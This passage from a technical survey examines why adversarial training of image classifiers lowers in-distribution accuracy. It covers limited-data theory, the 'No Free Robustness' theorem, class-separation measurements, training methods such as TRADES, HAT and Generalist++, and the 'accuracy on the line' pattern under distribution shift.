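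With 40 examples, ordinary training finds a straight line, which is about right at every whole number, including those missing from the sample. Robust training has to flatten the curve around each training example, so the curve must bend between examples and is inaccurate at the missing numbers. With 25,000 examples, no whole numbers are missing, and the robust curve has the lower error because it also gets the rare inputs beside the whole numbers right. The loss is convex, so training reaches the best fit in every case, and failed optimization cannot explain the difference.

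When Raghunathan and colleagues made the true function flat, robust training had lower error than standard training at every sample size. Robust training hurts accuracy in the staircase problem because the robust function is more complicated than a line that fits most of the data.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, studied the mechanism in linear regression without noise. In their smallest example, the true coefficients are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the only training example is $(0,0,1)$, with label 1. Many models fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest coefficients, $(0,0,1)$. Adding an altered copy, $(1,1,0)$, whose correct label is also 1, forces the first two coefficients to sum to 1, and the smallest pair that does so is ½ and ½. This moves the first coefficient towards its true value of 1 but the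 second away from its true value of 0.

The effect on ID error depends on how much each feature varies. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and the first two both have variance 1, the copy lowers the ID error from 1 to 0.5. If the second feature instead has variance 10, the copy raises the ID error from 1 to 2.75, because a mistake in that feature's coefficient adds ten times as much to the error.

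In general, the extra data reduce the ID error by

$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, $v$ is the part of the true coefficients that the extra data newly pin down, and $w$ is the part that remains undetermined. The first term is never negative. The second can be, because fitting the extra data also changes what the model predicts in directions it knows nothing about. In the example with variance 10 the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75. With enough data to determine every coefficient, $w$ is zero and the harm disappears. It also disappears when all features are uncorrelated and equally variable, however few examples there are. The cost therefore needs both a shortage of data and a preference for small coefficients that doesn't suit the data.

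### Robust self-training

In these examples the ordinary model does well on typical inputs, and robust training makes some of its predictions worse. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, uses the ordinary model to prevent this. The method trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a new model robustly on both sets of data.

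In the three-feature example with variance 10, the new model must still fit the training example and its altered copy. Of the models that do, training selects the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, its coefficients are $(10/11, 1/11, 1)$ and its ID error is about 0.09, well below either earlier model's. Training keeps the second coefficient small because the second feature varies a lot across the unlabelled inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher ID error than the ordinary model it starts from, and that its worst-case error equals its ID error.

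They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs and $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

| Training method | Unlabelled images | ID accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Unlabelled data raised both accuracies of the robust network by a lot. In the fairest comparison, between the two networks that used the same images, the remaining accuracy loss from robust training is 4.6 points, down from 7.9, so robust self-training removed less than half of the original loss at this radius.

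Robust self-training looks better at smaller radii. A smaller network reached 94.6% ID accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this by 0.5 points at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ and by 1.9 points at 2/255, while robust self-training raised it to 95.6% and 95.2%. But the ordinary network was trained without the unlabelled images that robust self-training used. In the table, such images raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 1.2 points, and a gain of that size here would lift ordinary training above robust self-training at both radii.

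### Whether more labelled data narrow the gap

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, the smallest with a fortieth of the images. The gap in ID accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the subset grew. They suggest that it would vanish with unlimited data, but this extrapolates far beyond the amount of data they tested. The 2020 experiments used radii of at most 2/255 because the network was too small to fit the altered images at larger radii.

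Tsipras and colleagues had found almost the reverse. With few examples, adversarial training raised ID accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as they added data, and eventually the robust networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones. They explain the benefit with few examples as a form of data augmentation. A network can learn little from a small sample about which changes to ignore, and it learns some of this by training on the altered copies.

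On digits, the two groups report opposite results. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training had the lower ID error, by a margin that shrank as the data grew, and they attribute the other group's result to a worse starting point for training. On CIFAR-10, both groups find a cost with the full dataset but disagree about whether that cost grew or shrank as training data was added.

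A theorem in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) suggests how both trends could occur. It concerns two classes in which each feature is Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier is linear, with a cap on the size of each weight, and the loss is $-y\langle w,x\rangle$. Let $m$ be the sample average of $yx$ for one feature. Ordinary training gives that feature the largest allowed weight, with the sign of $m$. Robust training does the same if $|m|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, and otherwise gives the feature no weight.

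With very few examples, ordinary training often gets the sign wrong, so ignoring the feature does little harm. As data accumulate, the sign becomes reliable and ignoring the feature does more harm, which widens the gap. If $\varepsilon<\mu$, the sample average eventually settles above $\varepsilon$, robust training uses the feature too, and the gap closes. If $\varepsilon>\mu$, the average eventually settles below $\varepsilon$ and robust training ignores the feature permanently. The gap then grows with every added example towards a positive limit.

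The threshold $\varepsilon=\mu$ is also the radius at which the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task become useless to any robust classifier. The loss of in-distribution accuracy comes from limited data below this radius and from the task itself above it.

Even below the threshold, the gap can widen for a long time. Chen and colleagues prove that it keeps widening at least until $n$ reaches

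$$\max\Big\{\tfrac32,\;2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^2 .$$

For features with $\mu=0.03$ and $\sigma=1$, that is about 1,700 examples when $\varepsilon$ is half of $\mu$, and about 10,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 99% of $\mu$. An experiment that stops adding examples too early could therefore show a growing gap that would have closed with more data. The results of Tsipras and colleagues may come from the rising part of such a curve and those of Raghunathan and colleagues from the falling part, but neither group tested this.

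The theorem concerns a loss rather than the error rate, which is a weakness. Halving every weight makes this loss worse without changing any prediction, so part of the gap may have no effect on accuracy.

Label noise also matters. In a one-feature regression with Gaussian inputs and noise, Chen and colleagues found that robust training did far better than standard training with one example, but steadily lost ground as examples were added, even at $\varepsilon=0.05$. This agrees with the result of Javanmard and colleagues that, when there is noise, any positive radius increases in-distribution error by an amount that more data cannot remove. By their formula, though, the increase here is only about 0.002, compared with a noise variance of 1.

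The choice of added examples also matters. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses an adversarially trained classifier in a simple two-class model where some examples are hard, meaning their signal is weaker than $\varepsilon$. In this model, adding hard examples to the training data raises ID accuracy on new hard examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

### The "No Free Robustness" theorem

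In the staircase problem, 25,000 examples are plenty. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that the required number can be far out of reach. Their "No Free Robustness" theorem states that for any number of training examples $n$ there is a family of two-class tasks with these properties:

- Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- One simple learning method reaches 100% ID accuracy on every task.
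- Every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the tasks and training samples.

Each input has $d=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$ features. All but the last are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the label is a fixed function $\phi$ of those features. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny positive number $\delta$. Ordinary learning is easy because the sign of the last feature is the label. But an adversary can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute $\phi$ from the other features.

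The tasks include every possible $\phi$, so knowing the label of one combination of features does not help predict the label of another. With 50,000 training examples, $d$ is 23 and there are about 4.2 million combinations. The sample covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, a classifier under attack does no better than chance, so its robust accuracy is about 50.6% at best. A classifier that ignored the last feature would have the same upper limit on its accuracy on unaltered inputs.

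The robust features here determine the label completely, unlike the strong feature of Tsipras and colleagues, so the only difficulty is a lack of data. The theorem proves that robust learning can need exponentially more data than ordinary learning, but it does not show that this is true for photographs. The example is extreme because a typical $\phi$ has no pattern to learn, whereas the shapes of cats and lorries have one.

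Upper bounds on the data needed are also exponential in the dimension $d$. For inputs between 0 and 1 that some classifier separates robustly with margin $\delta$ in every feature, Prach and Lampert prove that $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples are enough to reach 99% robust accuracy at half the margin by copying the label of the nearest training example. Morris and colleagues' bound on the distance between the robust and Bayes boundaries requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples to carry over to finite samples, where $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $C=2$ and ten dimensions, that is $10^{20}$ examples. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 behaves as if it had about 28 dimensions, and that the nearest-example method would need at least $10^{31}$ images. Neural networks generalise from images much better than this method does, so they may need far fewer.

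Prach and Lampert's experiments give some evidence that CIFAR-10 resembles a milder version of the theorem's setting. They removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving 2% of the variance, and an ordinary network still reached 85% ID accuracy on what remained. The images therefore contain faint features that predict the label well. They also trained networks whose robustness they could certify against changes of Euclidean size up to 36/255. Each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 points. These networks could fit the training images robustly, as the one in the 2019 study did, but Prach and Lampert caution that this shows only that the networks have enough capacity for the available images, not for the whole distribution.

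### Larger and synthetic training sets

Training ordinary models on more images makes them more robust, but large increases in data bring small gains. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in the success rate of attacks, partly because the models trained on more data were also larger. The attacks were masks, corruptions and changes of style rather than tiny changes to pixels.

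Robust training gains much more from extra data, including images that a generative model has made up. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different numbers of synthetic images:

| Synthetic images | Network | ID accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | WRN-34-10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
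| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The networks with synthetic images also trained for longer, and the last is much larger, so the extra data do not account for all of the improvement. Ordinary networks have little room left to improve on CIFAR-10, so most of the rise in ID accuracy must reflect a smaller gap between robust and ordinary networks. On ImageNet, a harder dataset with a thousand kinds of object, adding 4 million synthetic images at 4/255 raised one network's ID accuracy by 2.5 points and its robust accuracy by 4.9. For another network, the gains were 0.9 and 3.3 points.

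This is good evidence that more training images reduce the drop in ID accuracy, but it is hard to square with the simplest version of the limited-data view. The generator for CIFAR-10 was trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so its images contain no new observations of the world. The original images must have held more information about robust classification than adversarial training extracted from them. Huang and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained the classifier, without synthetic images, to make its internal representation of each image resemble the generator's. ID accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. This fits the linear example of Raghunathan and colleagues, where accuracy fell because there was too little data and the training method favored an unsuitable model among those that fit the data. A method that favors more suitable models can make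 up for some of the missing data.

More data may not remove the whole loss of accuracy at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). Their best network reached 74% robust accuracy. The fitted curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality.

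In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images. The attack had changed roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fitted. For those images, the assumption that allowed changes never alter the right answer is false, and robust training at this radius trains the model to give the wrong label. A limit on robust accuracy does not by itself lower ID accuracy. But where allowed changes can move an image of one class into the region of another, as in the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, some of the loss of ID accuracy could remain however much data there is.

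## The view that the cost comes from restricted models and badly chosen sets

More data helps only if the model can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust and the training labels are correct throughout the uncertainty set. Some researchers think that such classifiers exist for photographs, and that current training does not find them because one of these conditions is not met.

### How far apart the classes lie

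The main argument that such classifiers exist comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They call a set of classes $r$-separated if any two possible inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. Let $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ be the set of all possible inputs of class $i$. Their classifier picks the class with the nearest possible member:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\;\frac1r\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big).$$

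An input starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class. If an adversary moves it by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the prediction stays correct. The classifier therefore has 100% ID accuracy and 100% robust accuracy. The classifier is also locally smooth, because moving the input by $r$ changes each class's score by at most 1.

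Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. They took the distance between two images to be the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem requires images from different classes to be at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
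|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed $2\varepsilon$, except those involving a handful of duplicate or very noisy images (three of 73,257 in SVHN). Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

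This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the theorem is about all possible inputs and the measurements are about a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets. In high dimensions, however, a sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap. An example is the task of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, where no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust at $\varepsilon = 0.06$. The theorem of Yang and colleagues would need a separation of 0.12. By direct calculation, in a sample of 50,000 inputs from that task, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the task is not separated, because its Gaussians overlap, but their measurement would not have revealed the overlap.

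Even if the classes are separated, the theorem does not show how to learn the classifier, because computing $g$ requires knowing every possible member of each class. With only the training images, $g$ becomes the nearest-example method, which needs impossibly many images on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues built proof-of-concept networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets. They take these as evidence that neural networks can represent such classifiers, but leave open how to train them.

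### Simple classifiers and complex ones

A trade-off can also arise because the model is too simple. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which every feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label 51% of the time. With 40,000 features, the sign of their sum matches the label 99.997% of the time. An adversary who can move each feature by 0.5 defeats this classifier, because the features average only 0.02 in the direction of the label.

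These features are much like the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, but here a robust classifier exists. It rounds every feature to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, which undoes the attack completely, and then adds them up. Its robust accuracy is also 99.997%. A linear classifier cannot round. Nakkiran proves that for linear classifiers that simply add up some of the features,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le(\text{ID error})^{\gamma},$$

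where the positive constant $\gamma$ does not depend on the number of features. As the ID error approaches zero, so does the robust accuracy. The trade-off therefore belongs to this class of models, and a slightly richer class avoids it.

Rounding works only because the features have two possible values, so Nakkiran adds a second example that has no simple fix. It has the same structure as the tasks in the "No Free Robustness" theorem, where a classifier under attack has to compute the label without the one small feature that reveals it. But here the obstacle is computational, so it remains even if the whole distribution is known. If the function is hard enough, any classifier that does better than guessing under attack needs a running time exponential in the number of features. Functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature, as Nakkiran concedes, but a function that is too hard for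 current networks would have the same effect.

Some evidence suggests that the cost in ID accuracy depends on model size in practice. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network with TRADES, giving the stability term a weight of 6. The smaller network had 97.5% ID accuracy, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training. It also classified only 97.5% of the unaltered training images correctly, so it was probably too small for the task. The larger network had 98.7% robust accuracy and 99.6% ID accuracy, slightly above the 99.5% of its ordinary counterpart.

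On CIFAR-10, size was not the main problem. The adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues, like that of Raghunathan and colleagues, fitted nearly all its training images even under attack, but did much worse on new ones. (*TART* (2024) cites evidence that even very large networks run short of capacity in adversarial training, because it smooths them too much.)

Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, with TRADES at a weight of 3, dropout raised ID accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% ID accuracy, so the gap shrank but did not close. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised both accuracies with TRADES, but with plain adversarial training it raised ID accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

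A large enough model may still not learn the robust classifier. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an artificial task with both simple and complex features. At small radii $\varepsilon$, adversarial training produced robust networks that used only the simple features. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeded the margin of the simple features, a classifier needed both kinds to reach 100% robust accuracy. Adversarial training then failed, producing networks with 50% accuracy with or without an attack.

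### How far an unrestricted boundary moves

The opposite extreme from linear classifiers is to allow any division of the input space into two classes. In this setting, an October 2026 theorem by Morris and colleagues shows that the robust boundary lies within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the Bayes boundary, or within order $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth.

The proof modifies the robust classifier wherever its region for class 1 bulges too far past the Bayes boundary. Suppose a bulge extends a distance $D$ past the boundary. Class 0 is more common there, by an amount proportional to $D$, so reassigning a ball of radius $r$ inside the bulge to class 0 removes errors at a rate proportional to $D$ per unit of volume. The reassignment also creates a new boundary around the ball, where the adversary can succeed. In $d$ dimensions, this adds errors at a rate of about $d\varepsilon/r$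 per unit of volume.

The ball has to stay on one side of the Bayes boundary. If that boundary has corners, the ball's radius can only be proportional to $D$. The cut then improves the classifier when $D$ is larger than some multiple of $d\varepsilon/D$, so the best classifier has no bulge larger than order $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. If the boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed size fits, and the same comparison limits $D$ to order $\varepsilon$.

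The theorem assumes that there are two classes, that data can occur everywhere, and that the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. The finite-sample version also requires both classes to occur throughout a bounded region. These conditions rule out classes separated by an empty gap. So this theorem and the one by Yang and colleagues, perhaps the two best theoretical arguments that the trade-off is avoidable, apply to different kinds of data.

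Under the theorem's assumptions, the bound on the distance between boundaries also limits the loss of ID accuracy. Near the Bayes boundary the two classes are almost equally likely, so misplacing the boundary there adds few errors. Moving it by $h$ lowers ID accuracy by at most order $h^2$ within a bounded region. The loss is therefore at most of order $\varepsilon$ in general and $\varepsilon^2$ for smooth boundaries, which is small when the radius is small.

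The constants may be very large for images, though. In the smooth case, the bound on the distance is proportional to $d\varepsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so $d\varepsilon$ is about 95 at the usual radius, while no two images can be more than 1 apart. Unless the remaining constant is below about 0.01, the theorem doesn't restrict where the boundary can be. Most of the data can also lie within a short distance of the Bayes boundary. In Tsipras and colleagues' task with 10,000 weak features, a typical input is only about 0.035 from it.

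The Tsipras theorem holds for every classifier, including unrestricted models, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. It is consistent with their own theorem because theirs assumes smooth densities, and the strong feature in the Tsipras task takes only two values, which violates that assumption.

The number of examples needed for the finite-sample version grows exponentially with the dimension, because the proof requires an example in roughly every ball of radius $\varepsilon^2$. Morris and colleagues expect that one example in each ball of radius $\varepsilon$ would be enough. With the 28 dimensions that Prach and Lampert estimate for CIFAR-10, the proof would require about $10^{84}$ images at $\varepsilon = 0.031$.

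### Changes that alter the right answer

Even an unrestricted model will learn mistakes if the uncertainty set includes changes that make the original label wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such changes among the errors of their best CIFAR-10 network, which had 93.68% ID accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, a record at the time. Three people labelled the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that the network got wrong, and on average they were right on about 64% of them. If people were right on all the other images, they would score about 90% overall, close to the predicted ceiling for networks.

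The human labellers did much better on the unaltered versions of the same images, so the attack caused many of their mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of its four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a clear picture of the wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

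The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The attack also targeted the network, and people might do worse against changes designed to fool people. Still, the study is further evidence that the distances between images in the dataset overstate the distances between the classes as people see them. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 0.21 apart, yet a change of 0.031 can be enough to make a person see a different object.

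Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the usual robust error is wrong even when the most likely label stays the same. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 90% for an image and 60% for an altered version within the allowed radius. The usual error compares the model's prediction on the altered image with the original's 90%, so it penalises a model that correctly predicts 60%. The true label probabilities therefore do not, in general, minimise the usual error. Pang and colleagues propose an error called SCORE, which compares the prediction at each altered input with the true probabilities at that input. The true probabilities minimise SCORE at any radius, so under this definition robustness and accuracy do not conflict.

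The difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities at altered inputs. If the error is measured with a proper distance, Pang and colleagues prove that

$$|R_{\text{usual}}-C|\;\le\;R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R_{\text{usual}}+C,$$

where $C$ is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius. Lowering the usual error at first lowers the upper bound on SCORE. Once the usual error falls below $C$, lowering it further raises the lower bound. In a one-dimensional example with $C\approx0.12$, SCORE began to rise at about this point. The model had become smoother than the truth.

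Pang and colleagues minimise the usual error, but measure it with squared error instead of a divergence between probabilities. This still trains the model to give every altered image the original image's label. The new definition removes the conflict in theory, but the training method only approximates that definition.

A radius can also be larger than the protection one wants. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a test of this with ReBAT, a recent variant of adversarial training. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 10/255 partway through lowered ID accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 77.6%, and raised robust accuracy only from 50.7% to 50.9%. (Balls of distributions can be too large in a similar way.)

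### Different treatment for different images

A single radius applies to all images alike, though some are much closer to another class than others. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) replaces the fixed radius with one for each example, equal to its distance from the current decision boundary. Training is then designed to increase this distance.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* gives reasons to go easier on difficult images. It compares the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images in CIFAR-10. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0 to 8/255, the network's errors on the hard images grew considerably, while those on the easy images barely changed. Late in training, the network's robust accuracy on new images started to fall just as it began to fit the hard images under attack, which suggests that it was memorising the hard images. To reduce this memorisation,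 the paper gives harder images less certain labels.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images that the network classifies correctly but can misclassify after an attack of only 0.8/255. Attacking these images at 0.8/255 during training, or not at all, hardly changed the final robust accuracy, and attacking them at 0.8/255 improved ID accuracy. Doing the same to the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on the most fragile images thus seem to lower ID accuracy while adding almost no robustness. Their method weakens the attack on these images and adds a term that encourages predictions to change gradually between altered images.

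Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training may also widen the margin too far in some directions. If the attack changes an image $x$ to $x+\delta$, their method, HAT, also trains on a helper image, $x+2\delta$. *HALO* (2025) explains that the helper's label is whatever an ordinary network predicts for $x+\delta$. This label is usually wrong on purpose, so the network learns to place its boundary between the attacked image and the helper instead of pushing it further out.

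Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, suggest another way adversarial training may lose accuracy. Suppose 60% of cat images show both ears and a tail, 20% show only ears, and 20% show only a tail. A network that recognises ears classifies 80% of the images correctly, and learning tails would help with the rest. But a newly learned feature is easy to attack, so using it can raise the robust loss on the 60% of images that show both. Adversarial training then tends not to learn tails, and the cats without visible ears stay misclassified even without an attack. Ordinary training does not have this problem, which would explain why guidance from an ordinarily trained network can help.

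### Whether these methods remove the trade-off

None of these methods has removed the trade-off on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Some raise ID accuracy but lower robust accuracy, and a few improve both. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared several of them on the same small network in *Generalist++*. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks.

| Training method | ID accuracy | Robust accuracy |
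|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.3% | 44.4% |
| TRADES, stability weight 1 | 87.9% | 40.3% |
| Weaker attacks (friendly adversarial training) | 87.7% | 43.1% |
| SCORE | 87.7% | 32.7% |
| Generalist++ | 89.1% | 46.1% |

The three middle methods gain between 3 and 4 points of ID accuracy and lose between 1 and 12 points of robust accuracy, so they trade robust accuracy for ID accuracy. SCORE did even worse on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, where its ID accuracy was 16 points lower than adversarial training's and its robust accuracy was slightly lower. Pang and colleagues had reported leading results for SCORE with a million synthetic training images, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the setting.

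Generalist++ improves both ID and robust accuracy over adversarial training. It trains one copy of the network on ordinary images and another on attacked ones, periodically averaging their parameters and restarting both from the average. On a larger network, it reached 91.0% ID and 52.9% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 46.1% for adversarial training. Its ID accuracy was still about 4 points below the 95.2% of the ordinary network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained. On ImageNet at 4/255, it improved on adversarial training by 1.5 points in ID accuracy and 0.9 points in robust accuracy.

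Choosing a radius per example has mixed results. In figures that Wang, Ye and colleagues collected for another small network, MMA training had 85.5% ID accuracy but only 37.2% robust accuracy, compared with 83.5% and 49.9% for adversarial training with averaged parameters. HAT does better, with 84.9% ID accuracy and 49.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023). Both figures are higher than those for adversarial training in the table, though the two results come from different experiments. On CIFAR-100, HAT's ID accuracy was 2.6 points higher than that of Wang, Ye and colleagues' adversarial training, and its robust accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

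The method of Wang, Ye and colleagues raised ID accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 83.7% and robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. These gains are smaller than the 1.4 and 2.4 points separating their baseline from that of Wang, Mo and colleagues, whose ordinary adversarial training on the same type of network scored 84.3% and 44.4%. The choice of baseline can also determine whether a method seems to improve both accuracies. An advanced version of the 2026 method, built on ReBAT, reached 82.8% and 51.7%. It beats ReBAT on both measures, but compared with adversarial training with averaged parameters, it gains 1.8 points of robust accuracy and loses 0.7 points of ID accuracy.

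## The view that accuracy on the training distribution and under shift rise together

The previous three views offer explanations for why robust training lowers ID accuracy. A fourth is based on comparisons of many models on natural shifts, which no adversary creates, such as photographs from a new location. On many of these shifts, the models with the highest ID accuracy also have the highest OOD accuracy. If this held in general, giving up ID accuracy would be the wrong way to prepare for a shift.

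### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested the models on new data from the training distribution and on shifted data, then plotted one accuracy against the other. Most models learned only from the training distribution, but they differed in architecture, settings, training time and number of training examples.

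The points lie close to a straight line when both axes use the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $p$ is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% a probit of about 1, and 97.7% a probit of about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, so the distance from 98% to 99% is larger than the distance from 60% to 61%.

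The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built in the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another photo collection | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built in the same way | 0.996 |
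| FMoW satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam animal photographs | Cameras in new places | 0.88 for pretrained models, 0.54 for others |

Changing the size of a model, its regularisation or its training time moved it along the line. Even networks trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 fell on the same line. Adjusting these settings therefore did not trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which robustness methods, including adversarial training and DRO, did no better than ERM on several natural shifts.

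### Why a shift can produce a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of the pattern. Two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift multiplies the means by $a$ and the noise by $g$, and adds a change of size $b$ to $\mu$ in a random direction $\Delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the probit of ID accuracy is $\langle\theta,\mu\rangle/(\sigma\|\theta\|)$, and

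$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy})=\frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy})+\frac{b}{g\sigma}\,\frac{\langle\theta,\Delta\rangle}{\|\theta\|}.$$

In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero, which leaves a line with slope $a/g$. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 95% ID accuracy has 87.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 99% has 94.8%.

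The argument that accuracy on the training distribution and under shift rise together fails if the direction of the shift depends on the model. An adversary chooses the direction to harm the model, so robust accuracy does not follow the linear trend seen under other shifts.

It also fails if some features are noisier than others and the shift adds equal noise to all of them. The added noise then changes the best weights in the same way as an attack does in Kumano's theorem, so random noise can create a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy without an adversary. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. $R^2$ was 0.44 when they added equal, independent noise to every pixel, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

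The linear trend also disappears on Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images and the shifted data come from a new hospital. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

### Effective robustness

Where a line exists, a better model will do better under shift whether or not anyone has tried to make it robust. To separate the two effects, researchers measure effective robustness, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, define as

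$$\text{OOD accuracy}-\text{OOD accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy}.$$

The line comes from models trained only on the training distribution. A model above it has positive effective robustness.

Positive effective robustness does not make a model useful. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a model's predictions with random guesses can raise it above the line. Take a two-class task where the line has slope 0.7 and a model on it has 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy. Using the model's prediction half the time and a coin toss otherwise gives 72.5% ID and 68.8% OOD accuracy. The line predicts only 66.2% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the mixture has an effective robustness of about 2.5 points, although it is far less accurate than the original model on both distributions. Robust training that lowers ID accuracy could produce positive effective robustness in the same way,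 so OOD accuracy has to be reported too.
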